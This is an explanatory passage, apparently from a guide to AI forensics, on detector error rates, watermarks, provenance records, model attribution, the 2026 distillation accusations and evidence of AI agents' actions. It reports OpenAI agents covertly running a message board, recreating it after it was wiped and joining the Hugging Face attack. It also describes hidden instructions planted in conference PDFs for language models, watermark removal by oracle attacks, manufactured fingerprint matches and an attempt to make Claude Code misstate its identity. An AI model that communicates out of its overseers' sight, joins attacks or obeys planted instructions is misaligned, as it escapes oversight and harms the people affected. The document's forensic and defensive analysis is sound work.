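Accuracy figures for detectors need particular care because test collections often consist mostly of fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. A program that always answered "fake" would have been right about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of nine commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, and none of three were on videos. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, of which 21 were genuine. A detector that wrongly flagged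 none of those 21 could still wrongly flag 13% of genuine images in general.

### Blind tests of deepfake detectors

In a blind test, the developers never see the test material and so cannot tune their software to it. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, ran one for synthetic speech. Twelve teams submitted software, which the organizers ran offline on recordings that the teams could not access. These are the results for the leading team, with the likelihood ratio that they imply for a flag:

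| Synthetic speech | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings flagged | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 79% | 5% | 16 |
| Compressed, resampled or otherwise processed | 67% | 7% | 10 |
| Disguised with car noise, echo or re-recording | 39% | 8% | 5 |

Even these ratios may be too high for casework. Trapeznikov and colleagues altered only the synthetic speech, whereas in a real dispute a genuine recording may also have been sent through a messaging app or made on a phone in a moving car. Their genuine recordings included phone calls and old cassettes, but nobody measured how often the software would flag genuine speech after the same alterations.

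NIST is developing a program for forensic deepfake detectors, but as of August 2026 its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* described plans, not results. The planned guidelines would have forensic examiners test their own tools on degraded evidence, such as low-quality surveillance footage, and repeat the tests after every software update. In describing a separate benchmark, NIST's *GenAI* cites a 45–50% drop in performance between academic tests and practical use.

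Some developers respond to these error rates by designing software to give fewer verdicts. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes a tool that tries to reproduce an image with each of several known generators. Generators usually reproduce synthetic images more faithfully than photographs. If all of them fail, the tool certifies the image as authentic, with a known error rate. Otherwise it gives no verdict. The certificate covers only the generators tested, so it provides little evidence about whether an image came from a newer one.

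### How a text watermark works

A text watermark lies in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works while the model is writing, one token at a time:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a possible next token.
2. Software uses a secret key and the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list".
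3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token in its usual way, and the process starts again with new lists.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists later and count the green tokens, without running the model. Call the green list's share of the vocabulary γ. A person who wrote without the model could not have known which tokens were green, so about γ of their tokens will be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

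z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number expected by chance. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07, so z = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give 4 as an example threshold, which about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts should exceed. This text exceeds it, and only about 1 in 90,000 unwatermarked texts would have a z of 4.24 or more.

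A watermark's false-positive rate can be calculated because the randomness comes from the key. A random number generator chooses the green tokens, so no human style favors them on average. With an ordinary text detector, somebody has to measure how often it mistakes each kind of human writing for a machine's.

The calculated false-positive rate can still be too low. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the z formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that suits large samples. In the example, an exact calculation gives 1 in 75,000 instead of 1 in 90,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that measured false-positive rates for the z-test were consistently higher than the theoretical ones. If a report uses the same phrase forty times, its tokens also get the same colors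 each time, and an examiner who counts them as forty independent results overstates the evidence. Counting each distinct pair of tokens once is safer.

False flags also accumulate when watermark checks are used for mass screening. A university that checked 100,000 human-written essays for a watermark at a threshold of 4 would expect about three false flags, or about thirty if it checked each essay against ten companies' keys.

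The test's miss rate on watermarked text has to be measured, because it depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing words. If 75% of the tokens are green, 65 tokens are enough to pass the threshold, but if 60% are green, it takes about 400. A model quoting a statute has almost no choice of words, so the bonus changes very little. Editing also weakens the pattern. If someone replaces half of a 200-token passage that had 150 green tokens, about 125 of the 200 will be green, and z falls from 7.1 to 3.5.

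Companies now use text watermarks on a large scale. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic applies a green-list watermark to Claude models released on or after August 2, 2026, and that Google has built its SynthID watermark into Gemini. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) says that Anthropic's watermark also covers older models. This difference would matter if someone cited a missing watermark as proof that Claude was not involved.

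According to InfoQ, Anthropic's watermark doesn't encode the customer's identity, so it could link a text to Claude but not to a particular account. It would also appear if a person wrote a draft and had Claude rephrase it. In the terms used for the biology essay, the watermark is source-level evidence, and someone would still need to show what the student did.

An outsider without the key cannot run this test, but can prompt a model many times and look for word choices that shift with the preceding tokens, as they would with a watermark. However, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) notes that a model may naturally have preferences of the same kind, which are indistinguishable from a watermark.

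### Hidden instructions in conference papers

In 2026, the organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used planted marks to catch reviewers who broke a ban on language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One review policy allowed limited help from language models, and the other allowed none. The organizers assigned the strict policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

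For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in the review. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people under the strict policy, about 1% of all reviews. Someone then checked each flagged review by hand to make sure the reviewer wasn't merely pointing out the hidden instruction.

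The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases is less than 1 in 10 billion, but the false-positive rate can be higher because a review might contain many phrases from the dictionary. As a rough illustration, if each review contains ten, the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about (10 ÷ 170,000)², or 1 in 290 million. Across 80,000 reviews, roughly the conference's total, the chance of one or more false flags would be about 0.0003. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review under the strict policy at 0.0001.

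That figure covers only coincidence, not other errors such as a mistake in the records of who had agreed to which policy. It is still a far better basis for an accusation than a detector score. The organizers claimed only that each reviewer had used a language model at some point in composing the review, and they made no judgment about intentions or quality. This was enough to establish a violation because the policy banned any use.

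Conference authors often have to review other people's papers. The organizers imposed a heavy penalty, rejecting 497 papers belonging to 398 of the flagged reviewers. An error rate can't determine whether the rule should make a co-author lose a paper over someone else's review.

A review without the phrases proved much less. In the organizers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but the method was public for most of the review period, so reviewers could remove the instruction or edit out the phrases. The 1% is therefore a minimum for how many broke the rule.

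The Transmitter reports that NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, has also used hidden prompts. One critic called them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defended them as "viable and feasible". Both can be right, because a method can identify violations reliably without improving reviews.

### Signed provenance records

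A provenance record documents where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. This account follows *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition.

1. A camera, AI generator or editing program writes a manifest, which lists such things as how it made the file and which parts it edited.
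2. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone changes the file.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate identifies the signer.
4. Later, a checking program verifies the signature, looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares the hash with a newly computed one.

If every check succeeds, the file and the statements in its manifest have not changed since they were signed. The statements could still be false, because a signature shows only who made them. How far to trust the record therefore depends on who signed it and how well they protected the key. Young and colleagues consider records from secure data centers much more trustworthy than those from an ordinary offline camera, whose owner may be able to tamper with it.

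Social media sites can strip the manifest when someone uploads a file. An invisible watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reports that OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark for its images alongside manifests. If the hash in the recovered manifest matches the file, the manifest is as reliable as an attached one. If it doesn't, the file has changed since signing, and the watermark alone can't show how much.

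### Missing, removed and forged marks

Finding a mark in an image is much stronger evidence of its origin than finding none. Suppose that half of all synthetic images come from generators that mark them, and that uploading or editing has destroyed four-fifths of those marks. Then 10% of synthetic images have a readable mark. If 1 genuine image in 10,000 also has one, finding a mark gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of the image being synthetic. Finding none gives a ratio of 0.9, which hardly changes the odds. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would show a similar imbalance as long as many generators don't mark their output.

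A missing watermark is stronger evidence against a narrow accusation than a broad one. A student might be accused of pasting 800 words from a particular watermarked model without changing them. If tests show that the watermark survives in 99% of such texts, its absence is about 100 times as likely if the accusation is false as if it is true. A missing watermark would not help a student accused of using some other model, or of rewriting the text afterwards.

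Invisible watermarks are often easy to remove. Young and colleagues cite research that removed them almost completely with little loss of image or sound quality. A public checking tool can make removal easier, because an attacker can keep altering a file until the tool stops finding the mark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. The risk gives companies a reason to restrict access to their checkers, but doing so also makes it harder for an accused person's expert to test a result.

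Forgery is more dangerous to an innocent person. An attacker can use an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph, and the tool will correctly sign a record that AI modified the image. A checker that displays only "AI-modified" would discredit a real photograph without anyone breaking the cryptography. Young and colleagues recommend showing which region changed, along with the original image. An attacker can also strip the marks from a synthetic image and sign it with a certificate stolen from a camera. The fake will pass as a photograph until someone reports the theft and the certificate is removed from the trusted list.

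Young and colleagues also worry that as provenance records become common, people will distrust genuine files that lack them. Someone who films an abuse on an old phone has no such record, and a court or newsroom should not count its absence against the footage.

### The EU's marking duty

European law could gradually make a missing mark more informative. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems, as far as is technically feasible, to give synthetic text, images, audio and video machine-readable marks that let software detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a company that builds on another's model can rely on that model's marking but remains responsible for compliance.

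The EU's marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, systems already on the market were given until December 2 under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in June. The law firm COBALT adds that content in circulation before August 2 needs no mark. Separate rules require those who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to disclose that the content is AI-generated, with some exceptions.

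An examiner needs to know when someone made a file and which tool they used. A chatbot that launched in 2025 could lawfully produce unmarked text throughout November 2026, so an unmarked essay from that month is no evidence that a student didn't use it. Even for later files, a person who runs an open-source model at home may be able to turn the marking off.

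## Tracing an output or a model to its source

Most AI output carries no readable mark, so tracing it to its source usually requires comparing it with the output of known systems. This can involve several different claims, as the allegations against Moonshot AI show. Moonshot's Kimi K3 writes prose that reads like Claude's. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were talking to Kimi were reading Claude's replies. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5.

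Tracing an output or a model to its source can mean asking which model wrote a text, which model is answering behind a service, or whether developers built one model from another. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A company can forward requests to Claude without training anything on the replies, and a model trained on Claude's replies still writes its own replies.

### Which model wrote a text

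AI models have stylistic habits. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the source of AI-written texts and explain their answers. According to the models' explanations, Claude puts spaces around its dashes and treats opposing views charitably, GPT hedges and relies on aphorisms, and Gemini stacks adjectives and uses clichés.

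Software can use such habits without naming them. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a program that learns how each family of AI models writes. It then computes how probable a disputed text would be if each family had written it, and picks the family that gives the highest probability.

This kind of comparison works well when there are few candidates and plenty of sample text from each. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports identifying the correct model out of four older ones 84% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy was highest on Llama 2 (94%) and PaLM 2 (88%), which implies an average of about 77% on GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. Mikros describes a classifier that distinguishes programs written by two closely related models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with over 97% accuracy.

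Accuracy falls when the disputed text differs from the samples. ATLAS was right 74% of the time when both the kind of writing and the model version had changed. That was 9 percentage points better than the best alternative.

### When the true source is not on the list

These programs choose from a closed list of candidates, but *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) points out that real cases are often open. Suppose a program can choose only among Claude, GPT and Gemini. It computes that a text has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ if Claude wrote it, 10⁻⁹² if GPT did and 10⁻⁹³ if Gemini did. (The numbers are tiny because any particular text is improbable.) Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 98.9% for Claude, 1.0% for GPT and 0.1% for Gemini. The 98.9% means only that Claude fits the text better than the other two. A fourth model that isn't on the list might produce the same text with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰,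 ten billion times higher than Claude's.

One remedy is to let the program answer "unknown", as some image-attribution methods described in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) do. A text program could give that answer whenever even the best-matching model fits the text much worse than it fits its own known output. This rule would also reject some genuine matches, such as heavily edited texts. The examiner therefore has to measure how often the program names the wrong model and how often it wrongly answers "unknown", which requires testing it on models deliberately left off its list.

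Desai and colleagues asked each detector to name the source from a single text, without a list of candidates. The test covered about 2,550 stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies.

| Model doing the naming | Right company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, for texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
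| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 credited 99.8% of the texts from the three big companies to the right one. Someone with an anonymous text instead needs to know how often an answer such as "Anthropic" is right. The figures imply that about 38% of the test texts came from the big three. Fable 5.2 credited about 970 of those correctly, but it also gave the wrong company for about 1,020 texts from the other eight. If all those wrong answers named one of the big three, an answer naming one of them was right only about half the time. Some named other companies, but the misattributions that Desai and colleagues describe are common enough to keep the figure below about 80%.

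Naming the exact model is harder still. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, probably because it had seen little or no text from the newer ones. The detectors had the same limit with human writers. Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of stories by people it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. A claim that one of this year's models wrote a text therefore needs evidence other than a detector's style-based attribution.

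### Which model is answering behind a service

A company that sells access to one model might quietly serve another, perhaps a compressed version that costs less to run, or a competitor's. A single reply rarely exposes this, because models choose their words partly at random and the same model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Testers therefore compare large numbers of replies:

1. They obtain a reference, either by running the model's published weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by using the developer's own service.
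2. They send the same prompts to the reference and to the suspect service many times, with the same settings.
3. They compute how much the two collections of replies differ.
4. They shuffle the replies between the collections at random, again and again, and count how often a random split differs as much as the real one did.

If very few random splits of the pooled outputs produce a gap as large as the observed one, the service and the reference probably behave differently. Suppose testers ask each for a random number from 1 to 10 a hundred times, and the reference answers 7 in 40 replies and the service in 20. Identical models would produce a gap that large in only about one in 500 such tests.

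In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied a test of this kind to companies that offered Meta's Llama models. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical altered model about 77% of the time. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave replies that did not match the weights Meta had released. If the test had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would explain only one or two of the 11.

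A mismatch between a service's replies and those of a reference model does not show which model the service is running, or even that it is a different model. A hidden instruction, a shorter input limit, a watermark or a compressed copy of the right weights could also change the replies. A customer who paid for the original model may have a legitimate complaint in any of these cases, but "this service is not running Llama as Meta released it" is a much weaker claim than "this service is running Claude". To support the stronger claim, the tester should repeat the comparison with Claude as the reference and find no difference, using a test that would probably have detected one.

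Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a company forwards only one request in ten, the difference shrinks tenfold, and the tester needs about a hundred times as many replies to see it. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a related problem with a tool, Anubis, that tests whether most of a set of computer programs came from a target model, allowing for a minority from somewhere else. Anubis computes how probable each program is under the target model, so the tester needs access to those probabilities.

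The results of a service test can also go out of date quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can update a model silently, which makes an earlier test impossible to repeat, and they list a reliable way to certify a model's version among the field's unsolved problems. A test run in December may provide no evidence about a conversation in June, so a customer who suspects a problem should save the replies, times and version label immediately.

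### Whether one model was built from another

The two main ways to build on someone else's model are fine-tuning, which trains its weights further, and distillation, which produces a new model with its own weights. Most of the well-developed tests detect only fine-tuning.

Comparing the weights directly gives the clearest results. Training normally starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they share a design and training data, while a fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat a naive comparison by reordering a model's internal units, which doesn't change its behavior, so the paper also presents a test that matches up the units by how they respond. Even a certain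 match doesn't prove that one company copied another, because both may have started from the same free model.

If the investigator can't get the weights, a behavioral similarity test may work. The tester sends the suspect model and its suspected source the same prompts, measures how often they agree, and compares that with how often unrelated models agree. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) evaluates this method on more than 600 models. The method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it declared were correct. The second figure would be lower in a collection where derived models were rarer.

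A model's owner can also prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model later gives the same reply, it is probably a copy. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2024) reports that fingerprints planted in 11 models survived fine-tuning. Filtering the replies or training the model heavily may still remove the fingerprint, so its absence doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied.

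Some fingerprints don't have to be planted in a model. In *TRAP*, Gubri and colleagues (2024) searched for strings of characters that made one particular model answer with a chosen number while other models gave different numbers. A single question identified the right model over 95% of the time and gave a false match less than 0.2% of the time. These rates give a likelihood ratio of at least 475 if the other models in the case resemble those they tested.

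None of this helps much with distillation. A distilled model has its own weights, and it never sees the secret prompts unless the distiller happens to send them. ATLAS partly addresses this by measuring which known model a suspect most resembles. It correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested. But even a model that wasn't distilled from another will resemble some known model most, so before relying on this method, a court should know how often it names a teacher for such a model.

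Watermarks could become more useful for tracing a model to its source, since researchers have shown that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark. They probably can't settle the Kimi K3 case, because that model came out about two weeks before the first Claude releases known to carry a watermark.

### How to manufacture a match

Fingerprints can also support a false accusation. Suppose an accuser has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give the expected reply to each with a probability of 1%. The chance that an innocent model gives k expected replies is

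C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of ten. For three matches this is 120 × 0.000001 × 0.932, or about 0.000112. Adding the much smaller chances of four or more gives 0.000114, about 1 in 9,000. An accuser who reports three matches out of ten therefore seems to have a strong case.

Suppose the accuser got access to the suspect model first, tried 10,000 different sets of ten prompts on it, and kept the set with the most matches. The expected number of sets with three or more matches is 10,000 × 0.000114, or about 1.1, and the chance of finding at least one is about 68%. The accuser can present that set and truthfully report a 1 in 9,000 result without mentioning the other 9,999 sets.

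An accuser can cheat even more easily by testing prompts one by one and discarding the failures. Collecting ten that match takes only about 1,000 prompts, but the result looks like ten out of ten, which would happen by chance about once in 10²⁰ tries.

To prevent this, the accuser should commit to the prompts and replies before accessing the suspect model. The accuser can keep them secret at this stage by publishing only their hash, the short code that also protects provenance records. When the accuser later reveals them, anyone can check that they produce the published hash. A dishonest accuser could publish 10,000 hashes and reveal only the one that happened to match the model's replies, so the rules should allow only one commitment or require the accuser to declare and count every commitment.

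The assumed 1% rate at which unrelated models give the expected reply also needs checking, because the conclusion depends mostly on it. If the rate is 5%, the chance of three or more matches in ten prompts rises from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 87. Someone other than the accuser should measure the rate on models that are certainly unrelated. They should also check whether a match on one prompt makes a match on another more likely, since ten prompts about the same obscure web page are closer to one test than to ten.

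Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser could produce convincing evidence of theft against models that nobody had stolen, including one behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. The accuser searched for inputs that would make independent models agree with the accuser's own model, then presented those inputs as a fingerprint.

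### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had used distillation against their models, according to Lawfare. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic gave the most detail and relied almost entirely on account and network records.

Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was running, and nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within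 24 hours of its release.

If Anthropic read its records correctly, this is good evidence of who collected Claude's replies. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the post describes the records but doesn't reproduce them, and it gives no error rate for the software that separates distillation from ordinary use. Anthropic says that one network of over 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which makes the two hard to separate. Even without those requests, some of the traffic may be ordinary work by the companies' own programmers. Anthropic has reasons to withhold details, since they would show distillers how to avoid detection and might expose customers. It also uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back its competitors.

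In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the figure was over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to WDEZ. The periods overlap, and an outsider can't tell from the totals whether traffic surged in the summer or Anthropic reclassified some of it.

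金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the September figures for the other companies. Moonshot allegedly sent over 23 million exchanges through 5,380 fraudulent accounts from May to July, and DeepSeek over 12.1 million in 14 days in July. Both allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and used its replies as training data. A customer could have tested for forwarding at the time by comparing the Kimi service with the same Kimi model on another host, if one offered it.

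The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Its passage on Moonshot lists 18 models that the company allegedly used, but gives no account records, sample prompts or test results. The introduction to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but doesn't name the company.

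Some details in the advisory can't be right. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The Moonshot list counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as two models, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and reuse. The agencies may have accurate intelligence behind a carelessly edited list, but readers who can see only the list have less reason to accept the parts they can't check.

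The best public evidence of output similarity comes from researchers, not the accusers. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2 had attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, so something seems to have changed with K3. But Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed 88% and 93% of the much older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, although the advisory says Moonshot trained K2 on data from GPT-4o. Claude may simply be their default answer for a Kimi model. The traits the detectors cited are better evidence. For example, they found Claude's dry wit far more often in K3 than in earlier Kimi models.

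Even so, resemblance to Claude can't show that Moonshot used Fable 5. The advisory lists five other Claude models among Moonshot's alleged sources, and the detectors almost never identify the exact version of a recent model. The accusation about Fable 5 depends on records that only Anthropic and the US government have seen.

For other companies, the style evidence fits the accusations less well. The detectors attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's recent models to GPT, though Anthropic accuses Alibaba and MiniMax of very large campaigns against Claude. This doesn't clear either company, because the advisory says Alibaba also used GPT-5, and Anthropic says MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, which might leave little trace in a short story.

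People also cite a model's use of a rival's name as evidence of its source. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's replies, but the model could also have learned the phrase from the many conversations on the web in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT. A service might also be forwarding requests to the real ChatGPT, or a hidden instruction might tell the model what to call itself. The advisory gives an example of such an instruction, in which MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, a real Claude model would have given a false name. The absence of a rival's name also proves little, since a developer can quickly train it away.

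China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and repeated its argument that American companies distill too, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who blamed American anxiety about losing technological dominance.

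These replies mostly address the accusers' motives and whether distillation is wrong. They don't explain the accounts, and a blanket denial is as hard to check as a blanket accusation. Moonshot could give a better answer than either government because it knows what it put into K3's training data.

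## Establishing what an AI agent did

Evidence of an AI agent's actions is less stable than a text whose authorship is disputed, because much of it consists of records that software overwrites, deletes on a schedule or never saves. Investigators therefore have to secure the records before they try to explain what happened. They can then work out what the records show and what might have gone unrecorded.

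### Preserving the evidence

Digital investigators normally collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have adapted this rule to AI systems, with the following order from shortest-lived to longest-lived:

1. the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite
2. the context window, meaning all the text the model received, including its instructions and any retrieved documents
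3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the working memory of the computer that runs the agent
5. logs of requests and replies
6. the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for relevant text
7. the agent's transcripts and saved notes
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the records of how the developer trained the model

Investigators can seldom recover the first three unless someone arranged to capture them before the incident. The last two can survive for years, but usually only the developer has them. The people an agent harms therefore often have the least access to the evidence that would best explain the harm.

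This order is only a starting point, because products differ. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts but deletes logs more than 24 hours old, which fits this order. However, its register of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for particular tasks) can drop an entry an hour after creating it, long before the logs are deleted. OpenClaw also deletes old logs when it starts up, so an investigator who restarts it to see how it behaves may destroy evidence if they have not copied the disk first.

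Emergency repairs can also destroy evidence. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had turned an internal server for software packages into a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company rebuilt the server after an outage in early July, and the rebuild wiped the board. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating there. By July 8 the agents had set up a new board. Copying a damaged server before rebuilding it takes time, but the copy may preserve evidence that nobody yet knows is there.

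Once investigators have a copy, they compute its hash and start a chain of custody, a record of who holds the copy and every transfer. This works well for files that don't change, such as weights. A retrieval store or an agent's notes keep changing, so investigators can only save their state at a known moment, and should state how long after the incident they did so. They should also record the model's version and settings immediately.

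### What each investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow their example of the fraudulent financial assistant to three different conclusions, one for each access level:

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's provider | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the steering | High |
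| The advice firm | Logs, prompts, customer histories, document store, tool-call records | The suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behavior, and the checks on transactions ran as configured | Medium |
| The regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The harmful behavior was systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in what the model read | Low |

The regulator also has to study a substitute for the original model, because the provider has updated it by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator can get better evidence only by asking the firm and the provider for records, and no standard procedure obliges them to answer in a particular form.

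These confidence grades rank the investigators sensibly, but nobody has measured how often a "high confidence" finding is wrong. Tracing behavior to particular training examples is an approximate technique, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe such techniques as indicators, not automatic proof. The provider in the example has the most access but may not be impartial, because a court might hold it liable, depending on who supplied the poisoned data. Its report deserves more weight if the firm or the regulator can check the training examples it relies on.

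Investigators often have more access to some evidence than to the rest. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which preserved it as evidence and meant that outsiders couldn't run it or experiment on it.

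The investigators also depended on OpenAI to choose the transcripts. They went back to OpenAI twice, partly because their early reports had noted gaps in the data. Some relevant activity was still missing at the end, so their estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack is good evidence of the scale, but not an exact count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data.

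### What an assistant leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert studied which traces an agent leaves by using cases in which they already knew what it had done. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and saved an image of the whole disk after each. Software compared each image with the previous one and listed every file created, deleted, renamed or modified. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed, validating the records against ground truth as one would a detector.

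They sorted the traces into five groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples in OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | How the model interpreted a request and chose a tool | Reasoning, or a summary of it, in the transcript |
| Identity and configuration | Which model the agent used, its instructions and its permissions | Settings file, its backups, files describing the agent's persona |
| Knowledge | What the agent had stored about the user and past events | Daily notes, a long-term memory file |
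| Communication | Who sent the agent what, and what it sent back | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions | What the agent did and what happened | Tool calls with their results, lists of scheduled tasks |

The transcript is the richest source because it contributes to all five groups. It survives even if the user deletes the conversation, since OpenClaw only renames the file. However, the exact context window is lost, and for many current models the transcript contains only the provider's summary of the reasoning.

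Other products may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their groups of traces with published studies of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and of the ChatGPT mobile app. Every trace in those studies fitted one of the groups, but the AutoGen study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions. Gruber and Hilgert's own results come from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and they did not examine working memory or network traffic. An examiner who relies on their study should repeat the relevant comparison on the version in dispute.

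### From traces to a timeline

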